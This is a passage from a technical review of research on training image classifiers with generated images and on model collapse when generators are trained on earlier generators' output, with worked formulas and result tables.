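The small generator's images soon stopped helping the classifier, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. Even when they trained the generator on 130,000 photographs, the average spread of its images within a class was 1.17, compared with 2.09 for real photographs. But they sampled it at a guidance strength of 4, which probably removed some of the variety it had learned. When the classifier was trained on all 130,000 photographs, adding one generated image per photograph raised its accuracy from 85.4% to only 86.1% with their own generator and 86.9% with Stable Diffusion 3.

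They also estimated how many generated images it takes to replace real ones. For a base of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, their fitted formula is

generated images ≈ 5,000 × 0.88 × (2.53^r − 1)

where r is the number of extra real photographs divided by 5,000. By this formula, about 6,700 generated images replace 5,000 real ones, but replacing 15,000 takes about 67,000. The fit is rough. In the actual runs, matching 5,000 extra photographs took about 10,000 generated images.

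Better generated images matter most when real ones are scarce. Wang and colleagues made two sets of 13,000 images of ten ImageNet animal classes. Stable Diffusion 2, with plain prompts and strong guidance, produced mostly close-ups of faces with uniform poses and backgrounds. Stable Diffusion 3, with varied captions and weaker guidance, showed whole animals in varied settings. A classifier trained only on the uniform set scored 59.9%, and one trained only on the varied set scored 71.9%. Adding 1,300 real photographs reduced this 12-point gap to 1.3 points, and adding 13,000 reduced it to 0.06 points. This is the clearest evidence that real images can make up for a generator's poor coverage. However, the comparison has no classifier trained on the real photographs alone, so it doesn't show whether either generated set was still useful once they were added.

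The effect of adding generated images depends as much on the classifier as on the ratio of generated to real images. Kua and Song tested eight ratios on six datasets, with four types of generator and four types of classifier, and trained each generator only on the classifier's training images. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with one of their diffusion models. The last column shows results from adding randomly cropped, flipped and otherwise altered copies of real images instead of generated ones, at one copy per real image.

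| Classifier | Real only | 1 generated per real | 4 per real | 8 per real | 1 altered copy per real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9% | 51.4% | 62.8% | 66.4% | 46.6% |
| Swin-T | 58.7% | 64.5% | 69.7% | 71.7% | 61.4% |
| ViT | 58.7% | 63.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 75.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 76.9% |

With generated images added, the three weaker classifiers improved a lot, while the strongest got slightly worse at every ratio shown. But the classifiers went through their whole training set a fixed number of times, so adding eight generated images per real one also meant training for nine times as many steps. Adding altered copies of the real images instead controls for this, because it adds the same number of steps. At one added image per real image, generated images helped the three weaker classifiers more than altered copies did. At higher ratios, Kua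 and Song found that altered copies were enough to produce most of the largest gains. Much of the jump from 41.9% to 66.4% therefore has little to do with the generator.

Kua and Song explain the ResNet-18 result by saying that a classifier already close to the best its design allows has little to gain. This explanation doesn't fit every case. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, their ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 94.4% when they added one generated image per real one. Wang and colleagues used a similar but deeper network, and its accuracy rose from 93.4% to 95.4% with one generated image per real one and to 96.4% with five. The two studies report similar FIDs for their generators, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

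To see which generators help, Kua and Song measured the largest gap between any classifier's error on real test images and its error on generated ones. On five of the six datasets, generators with larger gaps tended to help less. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.03 for the diffusion model with the best FID and 0.77 for a variational autoencoder, whose blurry images barely improved accuracy. The gaps and the accuracy gains are calculated partly from the same test errors, which could create some of this relationship.

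Replacing real images with generated ones is a harsher test than adding generated ones. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) trained a network to detect bubbles in laboratory images, varying the share of generated images in a training set fixed at 2,240 images. Accuracy was essentially unchanged with up to 25% generated images and at least 99.17% with 50% to 75%, but dropped markedly with 100%. Bubbles are a simple target, so on a task with more varied images, accuracy would probably start to fall at a lower share of generated images.

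### Letting the classifier choose

Many generated images repeat what a classifier has already learned, so Askari-Hemmat and colleagues use the classifier to direct the generator. They first train it on the real images, then steer sampling towards images it classifies with high uncertainty, measured by H, the entropy of its class probabilities. If it assigns a picture a 99% probability of being a terrier and 1% of being a fox, H is 0.06. If it assigns 50% to each, H is 0.69. At each denoising step, the program predicts the finished image, computes H and adjusts the image slightly to raise H. The prompt keeps the image in its intended class, and a real photograph of that class, supplied with the prompt, keeps the style close to the real data.

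This uses the classifier's feedback only once, although the images it finds difficult change as it learns. A later paper from the same group, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, repeats the process during training. The method, Deliberate Practice, works as follows:

1. Generate a starting set with ordinary sampling, such as 130,000 images for 100 ImageNet classes, and begin training the classifier on it.
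2. Check the classifier's accuracy on real validation photographs at regular intervals.
3. When accuracy has not improved for a set number of checks, generate a new batch of images, steering each towards high entropy under the current classifier.
4. Add the new images to the old ones and resume training on all of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then lower the learning rate and finish without adding more images.

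For "school bus", the early rounds produced buses in odd colours or grey. Later rounds produced unusual shapes and viewpoints, presumably because the classifier had learned to handle unusual colours.

With the same classifier and number of training steps, Deliberate Practice needed 400,000 images of the 100 classes to match the best result from ordinary sampling, which took 3 million. On all 1,000 classes, 640,000 images beat the best result from 13 million. Each steered image takes 1.82 times as long to generate, so generating the 640,000 took about one-eleventh as long as generating the 13 million. Generating a large pool and keeping only the images the classifier was least sure about also worked, but took about five times as much compute for similar accuracy. Too much steering lowered accuracy, probably because some of the images the classifier was least sure about were malformed.

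These classifiers were trained only on generated images, and real images were used only for validation and testing. The best reached 55.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.6% for one trained on real photographs. Choosing the generated images well meant that many fewer were needed, but most of the accuracy gap remained.

The 2023 method added its generated images to real ones. On ImageNet-LT it reached 64.7% accuracy with 1.3 million generated images, while an earlier method, Fill-Up, reached 63.7% with 2.6 million. The 2023 method's most useful images had the worst coverage. Steering by entropy gave a coverage score of 0.61 and 65.7% accuracy on the validation photographs, while steering by a measure of difficulty based on distance from the centre of the class gave a coverage score of 0.82 but only 57.7% accuracy. When real photographs already show the typical members of a class, the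 generator may not need to cover them again, so a coverage score for the generated images alone may be a poor measure of their usefulness.

### Rare groups and the average

Adding generated images can raise average accuracy without improving accuracy for a rare group. NICO++ is a collection of photographs showing 60 kinds of animal and object in six settings, such as grass, rock and water. The number of training photographs for each combination of subject and setting ranges from none to 811. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues generated 229,000 images to bring every combination up to 811, then measured average accuracy and accuracy on the worst combination.

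| Training images | Average accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 85.3% | 35.0% |
| Real only, best earlier method for uneven data | 85.2% | 43.3% |
| Real and generated, ordinary sampling | 86.0% | 32.7% |
| Real and generated, steered by entropy | 85.3% | 49.2% |

Ordinary sampling raised the average slightly but did not improve the worst combination, even though the prompts named both the object and the setting. The drop from 35.0% to 32.7% is within the margin of error, so it is not good evidence of harm. Steering raised the worst combination by 14 points over standard training but left the average unchanged, so a comparison of averages alone would favor ordinary sampling.

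Average accuracy can also hide losses on common classes. On Places-LT, Fill-Up averaged 42.6% and steering by entropy averaged 42.8% with the same number of generated images. Steering was 4.9 points more accurate than Fill-Up on classes with fewer than 20 real photographs and 4.0 points less accurate on classes with more than 100. On ImageNet-LT, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also added steered images to a method that starts from CLIP. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3% on rare classes and fell from 84.5% to 83.6% on common ones, while the average barely changed.

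Medical studies often don't report accuracy for each class. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, Kua and Song found that adding eight generated images per real one could raise a classifier's overall accuracy from 78.4% to 82.8% or lower it from 77.6% to 72.6%, depending on the generator and classifier. One class makes up two thirds of the test set, so neither result shows how accuracy changed on the rarest lesion, which had 72 training images.

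### Does the generator add anything to its own training data?

Generators such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion were trained on far more images than any of these classifiers. In the ImageNet-100 table, Stable Diffusion 3 raised accuracy to 64.8%, compared with 36.6% for the generator trained only on the 6,500 photographs. This is probably because Stable Diffusion 3 added information about the classes that the small set lacked, but the two generators also differed in design and prompts, which may explain part of the 28-point gap.

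The opposing argument is that the generator's knowledge came from real images, and that using those images directly works better. Burg et al. (2023), in *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation*, tested this by searching a diffusion model's training data for the nearest neighbours of the images in the task. They found that adding these real images improved classifiers more than adding generated ones, even when the generator had been adapted to the task. Geng and colleagues got the same result in their fine-tuning experiments. They criticise many earlier studies, as they do SynCLR, for choosing generated images to suit the task but not doing the same with real images.

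These two studies control for outside data by retrieving it. Kua and Song exclude it instead, as do Wang and colleagues with their own generators. Azizi and colleagues do neither, so their gains on ImageNet could come from Imagen's training images. The gains from steering on NICO++ and the long-tailed datasets could also come from the generator's training images. Choosing images to suit the classifier clearly beat ordinary sampling from the same generator, but choosing real images from its training data in the same way might have worked as well or better. Geng and colleagues measured only accuracy and left robustness and fairness to later work, so their comparison doesn't show what is best for rare groups.

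Generated images can improve a classifier without adding new information, as the experiments without outside data show. A generator trained only on the classifier's training images has no information about the world beyond them. But its design favours some ways of filling in between those images, much as flipping a photograph relies on the assumption that a mirrored dog is still a dog. Wang and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 85.0% without any augmentation, 89.0% with random flips, 89.9% with random crops, and 90.5% with generated images. Generated images also helped when added to flips and crops, so they didn't just duplicate the benefit of those methods.

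Retrieval requires a relevant outside collection. Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate microscope images of blood cells, but the results looked little like real ones. A generator they trained on about 12,000 real cell images, with no outside data, raised accuracy from 97.8% to 98.6%.

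## Training new generators on the output of old ones

A generator can pass its gaps on to generators trained on its output. Suppose a generator makes images of terriers on boats at half the real rate, and each later generator trains on the previous one's output and halves the rate again. The fifth generator would make them at about 3% of the real rate. Researchers call such a chain a "self-consuming loop" and call the decline it can cause "model collapse".

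These loops lose variety in two ways. A finite sample leaves out some kinds of image by chance, though a larger sample reduces this loss. Sampling methods such as classifier-free guidance also produce a narrower range of images than the model has learned, and a larger sample does not fix this.

### Loss from finite samples

The simplest case uses single numbers. Draw n numbers from a bell curve with variance σ², fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean x̄:

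s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Measured from the true mean, the expected value would be σ². But x̄ sits closer to the sample than the true mean does, and its own expected squared error is σ²/n. The expected fitted variance is therefore

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(n − 1)/n

Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. With n = 100, the factor is 0.99, so the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. Most runs keep less than this, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise the average. The median run keeps about 13%.

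Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate unbiased, so the expected variance never changes, but the spread still vanishes. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that the expected standard deviation shrinks by a constant factor each round, about 0.9975 for n = 100. The average variance stays constant because a shrinking share of runs have increasingly large variances.

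With large samples, this loss is very slow. The expected variance halves in about 0.69n rounds, or roughly 35,000 rounds for samples of 50,000 numbers. Rare types can disappear much sooner. Suppose terriers on boats make up one in 10,000 images, and each generator exactly reproduces the frequencies in a training set of 10,000 images drawn from the previous one, so that a type missing from one training set is missing from all later ones. The terriers have a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, 73% within five rounds and 84% within ten.

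*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the best-known account of this loss, distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses the improbable tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which little variety remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each new generator exactly copies the frequencies in its sample, all types but one eventually disappear. Real generators also make other errors, because their design can't represent the distribution or their training is imperfect. They can also produce images they haven't seen, so exact copying is only a rough guide to how fast they lose rare types.

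### Loss from biased sampling

Suppose each sampler produces only 80% of the variance its model has learned, as might happen with guidance. After ten rounds, only 11% of the original variance would remain (0.8^10), even with unlimited samples. Finite sampling alone, with 100 samples per round, would leave 90%.

Real data can slow or stop this decline, depending on how developers mix it in. The table follows the same bell curve, with samples so large that chance has no effect.

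| What each new model trains on | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest generated data | 11% | almost none |
| The original real data and all generated data so far, in equal batches | 66% | 43% |
| 10% real, 90% newest generated | 38% | 36% |
| 50% real, 50% newest generated | 83% | 83% |

Keeping all the old data greatly slows the loss of variance, but the variance still falls towards zero as the share of real data shrinks. Keeping the share of real data constant stops the decline at a level below the original.

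### Three kinds of loop

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues tested loops in which new image generators are trained on the output of earlier ones. They used StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and a diffusion model on handwritten digits. They trained each new model from scratch and tracked FID, precision and recall.

In Alemohammad and colleagues' first loop, each model after the first trained only on generated images. Without biased sampling, precision and recall both fell. Cross-hatched artefacts spread over the faces, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. They then repeated the loop with biased sampling, using truncation of 0.7 for the faces and guidance equivalent to γ = 2 for the digits. Precision now rose, but recall fell faster than before, reaching zero for the digits even though they still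 looked real.

The second loop kept the original real images in every training set. The same decline occurred more slowly.

The third loop added fresh real images each round, and the models' quality settled at a level that did not depend on the first model. For digits, with 2,000 fresh and 2,000 generated images per round, FID converged to the same value whether the first model had trained on 2,000 or 3,000 images. In simulations with Gaussian distributions, a modest amount of generated data improved the models because it carried information from earlier real samples. Amounts above a threshold made the models worse, and more strongly biased sampling lowered that threshold.

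Later theory extends this kind of analysis to diffusion models. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error each generation adds and tracks that error through the training loop. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) characterises the distribution such a loop approaches when every round has the same share of fresh data.

### The accumulation reply

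Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that many of these experiments discard the old data each round, whereas data on the web accumulate. They prove for linear regression that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's generated data replace the old data. If the data accumulate instead, the newest batch is 1/i of the total at round i, so its random error shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), so the error stays below that multiple of the first model's error.

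The larger dataset alone does not explain this, because when the training set grows just as fast but contains only the newest model's output, the terms shrink as 1/i and their sum still grows without limit, though slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders on the CelebA faces. When generated faces replaced the old data, the models eventually produced essentially one face. When the data accumulated, error rose much more slowly, and the faces still varied in major ways such as gender but no longer showed details such as glasses and accessories. The bound also covers only unbiased sampling, and the table above shows why that matters. In the group's text experiments, accumulation prevented decline even with strongly biased sampling, but those loops ran for only five rounds.

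Alemohammad and colleagues let generated images accumulate alongside a fixed set of real images in their StyleGAN2 training loop, and the model's recall still fell. The two results are compatible, because an error can rise for several generations and still be bounded.

Training on a growing set of images also takes more computation each round. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) studies image diffusion models that train on a fixed-size sample of all the images accumulated so far, so real images make up only about 1/n of the sample by round n. It describes collapse as a shift from producing new images to memorising training images. Selecting more varied images for each round reduced memorisation and FID.

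### How much real data is enough?

Bertrand and colleagues studied retraining that keeps all the real images and adds only the newest generated ones. They proved that it is stable if the first model is good enough and the share of generated images is small enough. If the model's design can match the real distribution exactly, fewer than one generated image for every two real ones is a small enough share, though this condition may not be necessary. With finite samples, the model stays near the best one its design allows instead of converging to it.

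They tested this by retraining EDM, a diffusion model, 20 times. On CIFAR-10, training remained stable with up to one generated image per real one. On small FFHQ faces, it was stable only with fewer than about one generated image per two real ones. Training on generated images alone made FID much worse on both datasets. Each round continued from the previous model's weights, which may help explain why these loops were more stable than those that Alemohammad and colleagues trained from scratch. EDM also sampled without labels, so it didn't use classifier-free guidance.

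In the EDM loops, recall rose while precision fell, the opposite of what losing the tails of the distribution would cause. This is weak evidence that variety grew, because malformed images can inflate recall.

Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping some real data greatly reduces the decline in quality, though their main experiment used text. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, each time on the previous model's output. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

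*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about maximum likelihood, models trained repeatedly on generated data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also shows that without some of those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even if the original data stay in the training set.

The dispute is partly about how to define model collapse. *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse* (2026) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a training loop avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. By that definition, a loop can avoid collapse even as glasses disappear from the faces it generates, which Shumailov and colleagues would call early collapse. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes preventing a decline from slowing it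 until it levels off, at a quality no better than the first model's.

### Rare classes in a stable loop

A bound on the average error gives little information about rare images. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) studied rare images directly in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one. They trained each model on 128 images, some of them fresh real images and the rest generated by the previous model. A classifier identified the bags, and they counted a bag as "typical" if the classifier recognised it at least as confidently as the median real bag.

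Some runs added noise to the generator's internal code for each image before it entered the next training set. For runs in which 20% of the real images were bags, the table shows how often the share of typical bags had fallen, after six rounds, below half its level in the real images.

| Real images out of 128 | Noise added | Runs that lost over half the typical bags |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 42.2% |
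| 72 | no | 8.9% |
| 72 | yes | 35.4% |
| 112 | yes | 7.8% |

With 72 real images and added noise, the classifier still labelled more than 20% of the output as bags in every round, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their real share, compared with 82% without noise. The noise turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier labelled as bags, and typical bags into atypical ones.

Rarer classes did worse even without noise. When bags made up between 1.25% and 12.5% of the real images, the probability of losing over half the typical bags exceeded 20% in 15 of 16 settings. Chance explains much of this, since 1.25% of 128 images is fewer than two bags. The experiment is good evidence that a class can keep its share while its content changes, but its failure rates don't apply to training sets of millions of images.

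### Filtering by human preference

People usually choose which generated images to post, and this choice is another form of biased sampling. Suppose a generator makes two kinds of dog equally often. Users look at random pairs of its images and post one from each pair. When a pair contains both kinds, they choose the fluffier dog 60% of the time. If s is the share of fluffy dogs, the share among posted images is

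s′ = s + 0.2s(1 − s)

Training each new generator only on the posted images raises the share from 50% to 55% after one round and to 89% after ten. If real photographs, split equally between the two kinds, make up half of every training set, the share settles at about 55%. Without the real photographs, a mild preference is enough to nearly eliminate a mode.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that when each new generator is trained on images people picked from the previous one's output, the output moves towards the images people prefer. It also proves that this loop can be stable when every round includes some real data. In experiments on CIFAR-10, where a reward model picked the images instead of people, the loop amplified the reward model's biases.

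*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes filtering synthetic data by several rewards that represent different tastes, a remedy that does not rely on real data. Variety vanishes under a single fixed reward, but using several can preserve some of it. The paper describes mixing in real data as only a partial remedy, which agrees with the bell-curve table. Neither approach aims to match reality, so an ordinary photograph that no group particularly likes could still disappear even with many rewards.

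People's tastes may also shift towards what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose preferences change with the generator's output. In this model, the training loop has a single equilibrium when training includes reference data, but behaves quite differently in the long run without reference data.

### How close are these loops to the web?

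Real training sets can hold billions of images from the web, so chance removes common kinds of image far more slowly than in an experiment with 128. People also keep uploading new photographs, so real training most closely resembles the loop with fresh data. Users' prompts add variety that a model does not produce by default. But commercial generators usually sample with guidance, and people select the results, so the biased kind of loss remains.

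Most of the experiments also follow one model that learns from its own output, while a web dataset mixes images from many generators. Mixing can partly fill the gaps if the generators miss different kinds of images, but not if they all tend to produce one sharp object in the middle of the frame. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) has begun to analyse human filtering when several models train on each other's output.

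The effect depends heavily on the share of training images that are generated, and there is little direct evidence about that share. Alemohammad and colleagues found examples of images from StyleGAN, DALL-E and two other generators in the LAION-5B web collection, but did not estimate what share of the collection was generated.

Neither of the two closest studies measures the share of generated images in a current training set. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified 12.33% of the images in a sample of election-related posts on X as AI-generated. A tenth of the users who shared such images accounted for 80% of them, so the figure could be very different for other topics or sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers a much broader sample of more than 5 million web pages, but measures only text. By August 2026, nearly 25% of the pages contained AI-generated text. The share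 was lowest among the pages most central to the web's network of links, so the amount of generated content in a dataset may depend on which pages its builders collect.

Developers can try to filter out generated images with detectors or watermarks. Alemohammad and colleagues warn that repeated training on generated images could amplify a watermark's hidden pattern, as it amplified the cross-hatching on faces.
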